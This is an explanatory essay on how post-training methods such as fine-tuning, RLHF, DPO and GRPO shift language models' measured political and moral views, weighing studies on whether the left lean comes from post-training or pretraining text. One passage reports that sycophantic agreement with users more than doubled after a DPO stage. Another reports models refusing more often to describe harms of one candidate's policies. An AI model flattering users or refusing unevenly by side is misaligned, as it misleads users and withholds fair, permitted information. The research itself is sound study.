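# How alignment post-training shifts the measured moral and political views of language models

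## How models are trained after pretraining and how their views are measured

A large language model is a neural network that developers train in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training after that, which turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, turns down some requests and keeps to a certain tone.

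Researchers have compared how models answer political and moral questions before and after post-training. The post-trained model usually scores further left on questionnaires from Western countries, and it gives more uniform answers on matters where people disagree. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the lean to preference training, others to the pretraining text or to the pursuit of truthful and harmless answers, and some suspect that the questionnaires do not measure the two versions in the same way. Much of the dispute depends on how post-training works in detail and on what a questionnaire score means.

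### What a base model does with a question

A base model continues whatever text it is given, even when that text is a question. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, a short piece of code and asked what one list in it was for. GPT-3 answered about half the time, but in the example they give, it continued with four options, labelled A to D, as though the question came from an exam. InstructGPT, the version OpenAI had post-trained, explained the list's purpose, though not quite correctly.

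Base models do the same with political prompts. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 sentence openings to the base and post-trained ("Instruct") versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". Given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote in the foundation's voice. It is hard to call these completions the model's views, because they match what a plausible writer of each opening would say. A survey of a base model therefore mostly samples the writers in its training text. The Instruct model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments for and against it.

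### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a response they want, and train the model to imitate the responses. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the responses, and the dataset held about 13,000 prompts. The model learns values from these responses. It learns whether to answer a question about abortion by listing arguments on both sides, taking a position, or declining, depending on what the example responses do.

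Other models now write many of these examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are all public. To train the reasoning version, the team used responses by DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, to general chat and safety prompts. It then filtered out, among other things, examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Filtering by political values is a political decision, although the paper lists it with data-cleaning steps such as removing repetitive text.

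Preference optimization comes next. It rests on comparisons between responses, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. In its original form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also use in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one response depends only on its lead in score, $d$:

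$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater prefers either one; a lead of one point means about 73%. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization or PPO) adjusts the language model so as to maximize

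$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, grows as $\pi$ diverges from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

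In RLHF, values enter the model through the raters and the instructions developers give them. Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters partly by how well they agreed with the researchers on which texts, including political ones, were sensitive. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. In the written guidelines for the final evaluations, the researchers asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and they counted avoiding biased language against a group as part of harmlessness. Instructions can also have unintended effects. The researchers had told raters to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it. They say the procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific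 group, mostly their raters and themselves.

Raters for that dataset agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to a single rater because of cost, so we can seldom tell from the data which responses people disagree about. Only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Much of RLHF's effect on InstructGPT's answers about abortion or taxation therefore probably carried over from prompts about other subjects.

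Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be computed from the language model's own probabilities as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to it are compared. Training uses a fixed set of response pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

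The effect of DPO depends on who or what chose the preferred responses, and it need not be a person. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, the team took every preferred response from Qwen3 32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and every rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The contrast is meant to teach competence, but the pairs also contain any other consistent difference between the two models' answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7B Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Pairs built by contrasting a large model with a small one produced more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. The experiment did not measure political views, but a political lean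 could plausibly transfer the same way.

A more recent method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), returns to reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a scorer rates each. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the baseline comes from the group's scores, so GRPO doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate it. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7, so training makes the 0.9 answer more likely and the 0.5 answer less likely, and has little effect on the other two. The original version also divides each score's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

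In mathematics or programming, a program can score answers by checking the result, so political views have little influence on the score. In September 2025, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* reported that training on checkable rewards was still largely limited to such formal tasks. Later that year, Olmo 3 extended this stage to general chat, which made up about a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model. Some of these prompts came from a collection of real conversations that includes political debates. For open-ended requests, another language model, again Qwen3 32B, scored each answer's quality from 0 to 1 without a reference answer. Olmo 3 therefore learns to answer questions on contested topics in ways this judge rates highly. The team also dropped the KL penalty at this stage, as was common by then, and reported no resulting instability. Without the penalty, nothing in the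 objective pulls the model back towards the variety it started with.

Developers can also train models to follow written principles. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, called constitutional AI, in 2022. The model drafts an answer, criticizes it using a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ratings. Written principles have the advantage that anyone can read and debate them. But when a principle is to choose the less harmful response, the model applying it must largely decide what counts as harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, also warns that AI feedback may inherit the biases of the model that judges the answers.

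Developers combine and repeat these steps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning, while Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then a GRPO-based stage. A study that compares only a base model with the finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of dozens of decisions and cannot show which of them changed the answers.

### The questionnaires

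Most measurements use tests designed for people. The Political Compass is an online test of 62 propositions, each with four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral option. One proposition is that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth, since no one chooses it. The result is a point on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The test is quick and familiar, but it has no scores from a representative sample of people, so a score can only be compared with the midpoint of the test's own scale.

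Survey data let researchers compare a model's answers with people's. OpinionQA, a dataset by Stanford researchers, consists of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults. Pew publishes its respondents' answers along with their party, age, religion and other traits, so researchers can compute how close a model's distribution of answers is to that of the whole public, or of a group such as Republicans over 65. The World Values Survey allows the same comparison across countries. It has run since 1981, has reached around a hundred countries, and covers religion, family, authority, trust and similar subjects.

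The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, developed in moral psychology, measures how much weight a person gives to five concerns: care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity or purity. A revised version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. In American samples, liberals put care and fairness well above the rest, while conservatives weigh all five more evenly, so researchers often interpret a model's moral profile politically. Dilemma sets measure moral views through choices instead of ratings. Each item is a short story that ends in a choice between two actions, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The score is the share of choices that favor a given consideration, such as saving more lives.

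Open-ended tasks let the model write freely, so the text has to be scored afterwards. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts eight models through twenty role-play scenarios on subjects such as sanctuary cities and workplace unions. Each scenario has four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three language models then grade the replies on ten traits, half associated with liberals and half with conservatives, and the grades are combined into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Claude is both a judge and one of the models tested, which Khetan and Khetan acknowledge as a potential conflict. The replies took firmer stances under this pressure, with commitment on a five-point scale rising from 3.08 for a direct question to an average of 4.47 during the role-play.

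### Formats, and what a score can show

A forced choice makes the model pick one of the listed answers. There are two ways to turn this into a measurement. One is to ask many times, with some randomness in the generation, and count. The other is to read off the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next token. If "A" gets 36%, "B" gets 24% and the remaining 40% goes to other continuations, the researcher typically rescales to 60 and 40. The method matters a good deal for claims about uniformity. With the randomness switched off, this same model would answer "A" every time and look unanimous. (Base models raise further difficulties, since they often put most of their probability on something other than the options.)

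Tam argues that forced choice may itself produce the left lean in the literature. A model that must agree or disagree that government should regulate corporations more cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. The Llama Instruct model did reply that way when given open sentence stems, and its text showed no discernible partisan stance. The argument is fair, but it rests on 84 prompts and one small model from 2024. Users also ask assistants to pick a side, so forced choice reflects some real use. And the replies in PoliticsBench were open-ended, yet seven of the eight models still averaged between 25 and 39 on the left side of the scale. It seems safest to treat the formats as measuring different behaviours, because open-ended questions let a model hedge (qualify, or list views without committing to one) and forced choice does not.

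Neither behaviour amounts to a belief. Khetan and Khetan say that a model does not hold opinions and mirrors patterns from human language. A "measured view" is the position that a scoring method assigns to a set of answers, and another method can assign a different one. For example, Tam also scored the models' internal activity along a direction that separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Nearly all the Instruct model's scores fell on the Republican side of the dividing line, while the text it produced was balanced.

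### Location and spread

Post-training can change measured views by moving the average answer to one side (a change of location), making the answers more alike (a loss of spread, or homogenization), or both. These effects are easy to confuse in studies.

Suppose the public splits 55 to 45 on each of ten questions, and a model always gives the majority answer. If five of the majorities are on the left and five on the right, the model's average position is exactly the public's. But two people picked at random would disagree on any of these questions about half the time, while two answers from the model would never disagree. If all ten majorities are on the left, the public gives 55% left-leaning answers and the model gives 100%. A study that reports only averages would then record a big shift to the left, even though the model agreed with the majority of the public on every question.

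Post-training changed both the spread and the mean of the scores along Tam's internal direction. The standard deviation across prompts fell from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the Instruct model, while the mean rose from 0.101 to 0.169. The change in the mean is hard to interpret because Tam derived the direction from the Instruct model and warns against any partisan reading of the base model's scores. In PoliticsBench, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen had nearly the same average score, 25.7 and 26.1, but the standard deviation rose from 8.2 to 17.0. That increase may mean little, since it comes from twenty scenarios and one pair of models. Both studies' standard deviations measure spread across different prompts, and a model's answers can vary widely between topics even if it answers each question the same way every time.

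Some loss of spread in a model's answers is intentional. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to know about the misconception, but does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Few would object to this on a factual matter. It is much less clear whether the same treatment suits a question about abortion or immigration, where people disagree about values, and the training objective does not distinguish the two cases.

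### Left of what?

A model leans only relative to some reference point, and the choice of that point can decide the result. If 70% of a country agrees with a statement and a model agrees half the time, the model is at the midpoint of the scale but 20 points away from the public. The choice of country matters as much. Britain's Conservative Party supports a tax-funded health service, which would put it well to the left in an American debate, so a model that matched the average British voter on health care would look left-wing on an American questionnaire.

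Language models used as judges have their own reference point for neutrality. Khetan and Khetan had their three judges score a deliberately balanced reply, which should have received a zero, and it averaged 15.5 points to the left. If that score is treated as neutral, the seven left-scoring models lean left by roughly 9 to 23 points instead of 25 to 39, a reduction of between two fifths and three fifths. However, a single control reply is a weak basis for moving the zero of a scale.

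## The case that post-training produces the political lean

A base model and the assistant built from it have the same architecture, size and pretraining text, so if they answer political questions differently, something in post-training must have caused the difference. This is the core of the case, and researchers can make the comparison whenever a developer releases both versions of a model. In most of the comparisons they have made, the base model scores near the political centre and the post-trained one scores to its left. The models come from the United States, France, China and the United Arab Emirates, and the questionnaires range from internet quizzes to academic surveys. According to this argument, if the pretraining text were the cause, the base models should already show the lean.

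The idea goes back at least to 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that RLHF made models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration.

### Rozado's tests and his partisan models

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, and ran each test ten times per model. On the Political Compass, whose axes run from −10 to 10, the chat models averaged −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions, in the left-libertarian quadrant. The other tests mostly gave similar results, except for the Nolan Test, which classed most of the same models as centrist. The base models scored near the centre.

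Rozado calls the base-model result inconclusive. The base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from those he got by picking answers at random. About 42% of the base models' responses contained no usable answer, against 11% for the chat models. Most of the chat models, such as Gemini and Claude, did not descend from any of the five base models, so he was comparing two groups of models rather than the same models before and after post-training.

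His second experiment is more direct. He fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already post-trained. One copy trained on 7.6 million tokens from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning writers, and left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written on request. It then scored further left on the tests. Another trained on 6.8 million tokens of the same kinds of material from the right, including *National Review* and books by Roger Scruton, and its scores moved to the right. The third, trained on material from a think tank that tries to integrate the two sides, ended up closer to the centre.

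Seven million tokens is about sixty books' worth of text, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus. The result therefore counters one objection to the case, that views learned from a huge pretraining corpus must be too entrenched for a little later training to shift. It can't show that ordinary post-training has this effect, because developers don't normally train assistants on partisan magazines.

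*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-8B on political text from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI generates with its own models. It then measured how much more often a model came to agree with a left-wing user than with a right-wing one. The difference was 13.1 percentage points after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. Because the training material was encyclopedia text rather than example conversations, this result is also evidence of how easily the lean moves, but it does not identify what originally caused it.

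### Matched pairs

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared four base models from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families with their post-trained versions. They used 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, along with a reworded version of each and a version with the opposite political meaning. They combined every version with ten lead-ins, such as "Please give your opinion on the provided statement", and collected three answers to each combination. Including three other post-trained models, they collected 88,110 responses. Almost all were free text, which a trained classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

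Faulborn and colleagues score a model on its responses to left-wing and right-wing statements. For each set, they subtract the share the model disagrees with from the share it agrees with. They then subtract the left figure from the right one and halve the result, which gives a score from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% gets 0.5 for the left. If it agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, it gets −0.1 for the right, and its total is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, as Faulborn and colleagues intend, since they do not count a model as biased if it endorses both a statement and its opposite.

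The base models scored around zero, and the post-trained versions scored further left in all three families. The post-trained models also stayed on the left whichever lead-in came before the statement, while the base models' scores shifted with the lead-in. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and far right when the prompt said "Please respond", so its average near the center is a poor guide to any single answer.

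The fullest comparison with actual voters comes from Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked the base and post-trained versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey of about 60,000 people. The prompt told the model to pretend to be an American voter and to answer "Support" or "Oppose". Each version answered every question five times in each of two answer orders, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They dropped a fourth pair, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. They placed the models on the single dimension that best accounts for differences between voters. On the 2022 questions, strong Democrats average −3.06 on this dimension and strong Republicans about 4.2.

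The post-trained versions clustered around −2.75 on those questions, slightly short of the average strong Democrat's score. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, compared with −2.53 for strong Democrats. Most base scores were within about a point of the scores of voters who identify with neither party.

| Model | Conservative answers, base (2022) | Conservative answers, post-trained (2022) | Leftward shift in points, 2022 | Leftward shift in points, 2024 |
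|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Falcon 3 | 37% | 20% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The convergence seems to me the best evidence, or at least the hardest to explain another way. The three base models differed by 20 percentage points in how often they gave the conservative answer, and their post-trained versions differed by three. If post-training only exposed the lean each model had picked up in pretraining, some of the differences between the base models should have survived.

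Llama fits this pattern less well. Its base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats, and post-training moved it one point further in the same direction. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it. For Llama on the 2022 questions, it substantially amplified a lean that the base model already had.

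They also report, as an exploratory result, that post-training makes a model's positions more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then computed the variance of the answers across the 2022 questions. Post-training lowered the variance from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen, from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon and from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama. The median voter has a variance of 0.79 and strong partisans average 0.61, so the post-trained models mix liberal and conservative answers about as little as strong partisans do.

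This sounds like a second finding, but it is the first one in another form. When every answer is 1 or −1 and a share $p$ of them is conservative, the mean is $2p - 1$ and the variance is

$$1 - (2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

The variance therefore depends only on the share of conservative answers. Llama's base version gave 26% conservative answers, and 4 × 0.26 × 0.74 is 0.77, which matches the reported figure. Variance falls whenever a model moves away from an even split, in either direction. The measure also uses only the most common answer to each question, so it doesn't distinguish a model that gives that answer nine times in ten from one that gives it barely more often than the alternative.

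### A lean that was already there

The Llama result is less odd given that Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, found base models that already favored one side. They asked each model to vote 100 times in the 2024 American presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. Of 18 post-trained models, 16 chose Biden every time. The base version of Mixtral 8×7B gave Biden 47 votes and Trump 53, while its post-trained version gave Biden all 100. The base version of Llama 3 70B already gave Biden 85 votes, and all 15 of its votes for Trump came when the prompt listed Trump first. Qwen 1.5 72B voted for Biden all 100 times both before and after post-training, so this test could not have detected any further shift toward him.

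Potter and colleagues also asked open questions, which leave more room for movement. For 45 policy topics they asked what each candidate's policies were, what good they would do and what harm they would do. They hid the candidates' names in the answers and scored the tone with a dictionary of positive and negative words. For the three pairs together, the gap in Biden's favor grew after post-training on every kind of question:

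- from 0.127 to 0.184 when the question was neutral
- from 0.070 to 0.159 when it asked for positive effects
- from 0.012 to 0.117 when it asked for negative effects

On neutral questions, about 70% of the final gap existed before any post-training. Vocabulary may account for some of that early gap, since an accurate description of a deportation program contains grimmer words than one of a solar panel subsidy. But models describe the same policies before and after post-training, so vocabulary alone is a poor explanation for the gap's growth. On questions about harm, nearly all of the gap appeared after post-training.

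Refusals may partly explain that last result. The 18 post-trained models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. A polite refusal contains few negative words, so if the average included refusals, they would have made the answers about Biden look more favorable. Refusing more often to criticize Biden's policies would still be a political difference in how the models behave, but it is not the same as praising those policies.

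The researchers say further work must establish which part of post-training increased the lean. Their results fit the strong version of the case less well than a weaker one, in which post-training enlarges a lean that some models already have.

### How far the pattern extends

The open models in these matched comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier. Most evidence on newer models covers only the post-trained versions. Aldahoul and colleagues placed 41 models on the 2022 voter scale, including recent ones from most large developers, and all of them scored on the Democratic side. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also finds larger instruction-tuned models mostly in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, and describes this as a tendency among models capable enough to engage with the propositions reliably. Weak base models, like weak post-trained ones, may score near the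 centre because they can't do this, which matters for the before-and-after argument.

At least one pair, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen in Khetan and Khetan's role-play test, scored almost equally far to the left. One pair is weak evidence, but a model trained only to complete text may handle a story better than a list of survey questions. If base models generally lean left when given a task they can handle, their scores near the center in the other studies would partly result from the questionnaires.

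In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues examine how instruction tuning affects the consistency of a model's stance on posts by politicians from 23 countries. They deliberately avoid a common left–right axis, so their results are not evidence for or against a leftward shift.

Different tests give different results even for post-trained models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire that voters use to find candidates with views close to their own. The models tended to agree less with members of the Swiss parliament the further right those members stood, with a mean correlation of −0.77. But nine leading models did not show the same lean when they voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of them voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. The lean also depends on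 the task in the American data, where the models that resembled strong Democrats on survey questions matched the Republican and Democratic sides about equally often on court cases. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the text of a bill or a case seldom makes its political direction obvious.

Post-training usually moves a model's answers to the left when the question states a recognizable political position. The model may still handle a dispute over zoning or contract law as it did before, so "post-training makes models left-wing" is too broad a claim.

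Even so, the common direction needs an explanation, because post-training does not move every kind of value in the same direction across models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh a person's own preferences against the norms of their culture. Instruction tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser degree Qwen, towards personal preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. Political scores mostly move left, whereas they should scatter in the same way if post-training merely disturbed a model's answers.

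### What a before-and-after comparison isolates

These comparisons all measure the combined effect of post-training, which changes a model's format, tone and willingness to answer. Any of these changes could alter a political score even if post-training included no examples about taxation or abortion. The comparisons therefore show that post-training as a whole affects political scores, but not that developers or raters taught the model left-wing positions. Rozado explicitly warns against reading his results as evidence that they did so on purpose.

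Aldahoul and colleagues describe post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by RLHF, but Llama 3.1 moved left even though, as Tam notes, Meta used no reinforcement learning on it. Reinforcement learning is therefore not necessary for the shift. Choosing between responses still might be, since Meta used both DPO and rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers and training keeps the best ones. Post-training also doesn't have to leave a model on the left, and the result evidently depends on which methods and data it includes. Faulborn and colleagues found GPT-4 fairly close to the centre, while GPT-3.5, from the same company, leaned strongly left.

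Agreement between developers is also weaker evidence than it looks if they share ingredients. Rozado raises the possibility that other companies trained their assistants on text written by ChatGPT and picked up its lean along the way. He doubts that this could account for every model he tested. But it does mean that ten families with the same lean may not be ten independent observations. (The same holds for pretraining, where developers draw on much the same web.)

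Rozado himself raises the most serious objection to this case. The lean could come from the pretraining text and stay hidden until fine-tuning makes the model able to answer, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. Suppose pretraining disposes a model to give the left-wing answer to 65% of questions, but the base model fails to follow 60% of the questions and answers those at random. It will then score 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 50, or 56% left. Politically neutral fine-tuning that taught it to follow every question would raise the score to 65%, and a researcher would attribute the nine-point leftward shift to post-training.

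Random answering by the base model probably doesn't explain the whole shift for the Qwen pair on the 2022 voter questions, where liberal answers rose from roughly 54% to 80%. If the disposition had been at 80% all along, the base model would have had to answer nearly nine in ten questions at random. Random answers would often have changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options, yet each base model's most common answers agreed across the two orders more than 85% of the time. However, this check would miss a model that supports every proposal regardless of content. Such a model would also give the same answers in both orders, and it would look centrist if about half of the proposals are conservative.

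Another version of the objection doesn't depend on random answers. A base model can imitate many kinds of writer, and post-training narrows it to one who is helpful, polite and careful not to offend. If people who write like that in the pretraining text also tend to hold left-of-centre views, the model may adopt those views along with the style. Rozado similarly suggests that a model might extend cultural expectations that are not explicitly political to political questions, through associations between words and ideas.

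*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) shows that such associations can make training on one subject affect a model's answers on an unrelated one. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of a model towards the political right and others towards the left, then had them choose between literal directions, such as port or starboard and clockwise or counterclockwise. Before fine-tuning, the model chose the option associated with "right" 47% of the time. The right-trained copies chose it 54% to 55% of the time and the left-trained copies 39% to 42%, while choices between east and west hardly changed. The experiment tested the effect of political training on non-political choices, and the account above needs the reverse. But if training on politics can change whether a model chooses port or starboard, training in good manners could plausibly change what it says about welfare. Post-training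 would then be the cause of the shift, but its direction would depend on which politics went with good manners in the pretraining text.

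## The case that the lean comes from pretraining data

If models learn from pretraining text which political views go with politeness, they may also get the lean itself from that text. On this view, the lean arises because more of the trillions of words a model learns to predict lean left than right. Post-training then only makes an existing tendency measurable by teaching the model to answer survey questions, as in Rozado's objection.

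If the lean comes from pretraining data, that would explain why companies on three continents, with different raters and instructions, built assistants that lean the same way, since they all trained on much the same web text. It would also explain why some of the base models Potter and colleagues tested already favored Biden. Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether the training text leans left, whether base models already show the assistants' positions in weaker form, and whether changing the text changes a model's lean.

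### What the training text contains

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so the direct evidence comes from a handful of open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and the 2023 research model Pythia. They chose models with no overlap in training data, so that a common lean could not come from shared files. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus and 200,000 from most of the other datasets, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text.

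Two language models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. "Neutral" covers both balanced political writing and text with no politics in it.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
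| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | Olmo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true ratios of left to right may be higher, because when the classifier was tested on news articles labelled by people, it identified only 59% of the left-leaning articles but 75% of the right-leaning ones. They could also be lower, because the classifier's instructions listed "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax", the tax's legal name in the United States, as a left-leaning one.

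As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%. This estimate covers only documents that the classifier had already marked as leaning, although they describe it as classifier-free. The larger left-leaning share is also not very surprising, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list count as left-leaning.

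The two post-training datasets complicate the pretraining case. Among documents with a political lean, 64% lean left in Dolma 3 and 86% in the SFT data. The SFT data also show a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined, including welfare and migration. Olmo 3's post-training therefore did more than teach the model to follow a format, since its examples had their own political slant. A defender of the pretraining case could reply that other language models, which also learned from the web, wrote many of these examples. The lean would then still come from pretraining text, but partly through those models.

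### Whether models match their corpora

Ceron and colleagues also tested whether the stances in a corpus predict those of the model trained on it. For each policy issue, they subtracted the number of documents opposing the policy from the number supporting it and divided the result by their sum. If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the corpus scores 0.5. They scored the models on a similar scale, from −1 to 1, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. Each model gave 2,160 answers per statement across 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

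Across the eight issues, the correlation was 0.92 between the Olmo 3 base model and Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the fine-tuned version and the SFT data. It was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and 0.66 for Pythia, whose result was not statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.88.

Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way at every stage of training, and post-training changed only their strength. This result is the strongest support for the pretraining case. Olmo 3 is the only one of the three model families whose post-training data and intermediate versions are public. However, the base model's stances were weak, and on two of the eight issues it had no statistically significant stance.

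The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on eight data points, and Falcon's confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also raises the correlations. Four of the policies, such as expanded welfare and environmental protection, are left-wing. Support for the other four, such as restrictive migration policy and law and order, is more typical of the right. Any left-leaning corpus and any left-leaning model will therefore both tend to score positive on the first four and negative on the others.

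Suppose a corpus and a model both score 0.4 or 0.6 on each left-wing policy and −0.4 or −0.6 on each right-wing one, and the issues on which the corpus takes a stronger stance give no clue to where the model does. The correlation is still 0.96. A high figure can thus mean only that both lean left, which leaves open whether the model learned its lean from the corpus. Scoring every issue so that positive always means left, and then correlating, would be a harder test. (There is one small sign that such a match exists, since law and order drew the weakest stance from most of the corpora and most of the models.)

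Another difficulty is that the four pretraining corpora are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model with a correlation of 0.88 with its own corpus must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.71 with any other corpus that similar, even one it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues plausibly suggest that this similarity explains why different model families have similar politics. But it also leaves little variation from which to learn whether a different corpus would have produced a different model. The Pile has the highest left-to-right ratio of the pretraining corpora, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model to lean slightly towards restricting migration. This is weak evidence against the pretraining case, because Pythia gave many invalid answers, but if models trained on more left-leaning corpora had clearly leaned further left, that would have been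 good evidence for it. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal".

### The Supreme Court cases

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more and narrower questions. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases for which an earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans whether they agreed with the Court. The cases covered subjects such as abortion, voting rights and lethal injection. They searched five pretraining corpora for documents about each case, using keywords and the names of the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the Court's decision, from 1 to 5. They then asked eight post-trained models the survey question 30 times per case.

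Two versions of an earlier Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 (after supervised fine-tuning) and 0.63 (after further preference training). Both matched the corpus significantly better than they matched the survey's respondents. This partly answers the objection that models and corpora agree only because both are left of centre. If that were so, the models should also have agreed with the Democrats in the survey, but only one of the eight, Llama 3 70B, did so significantly.

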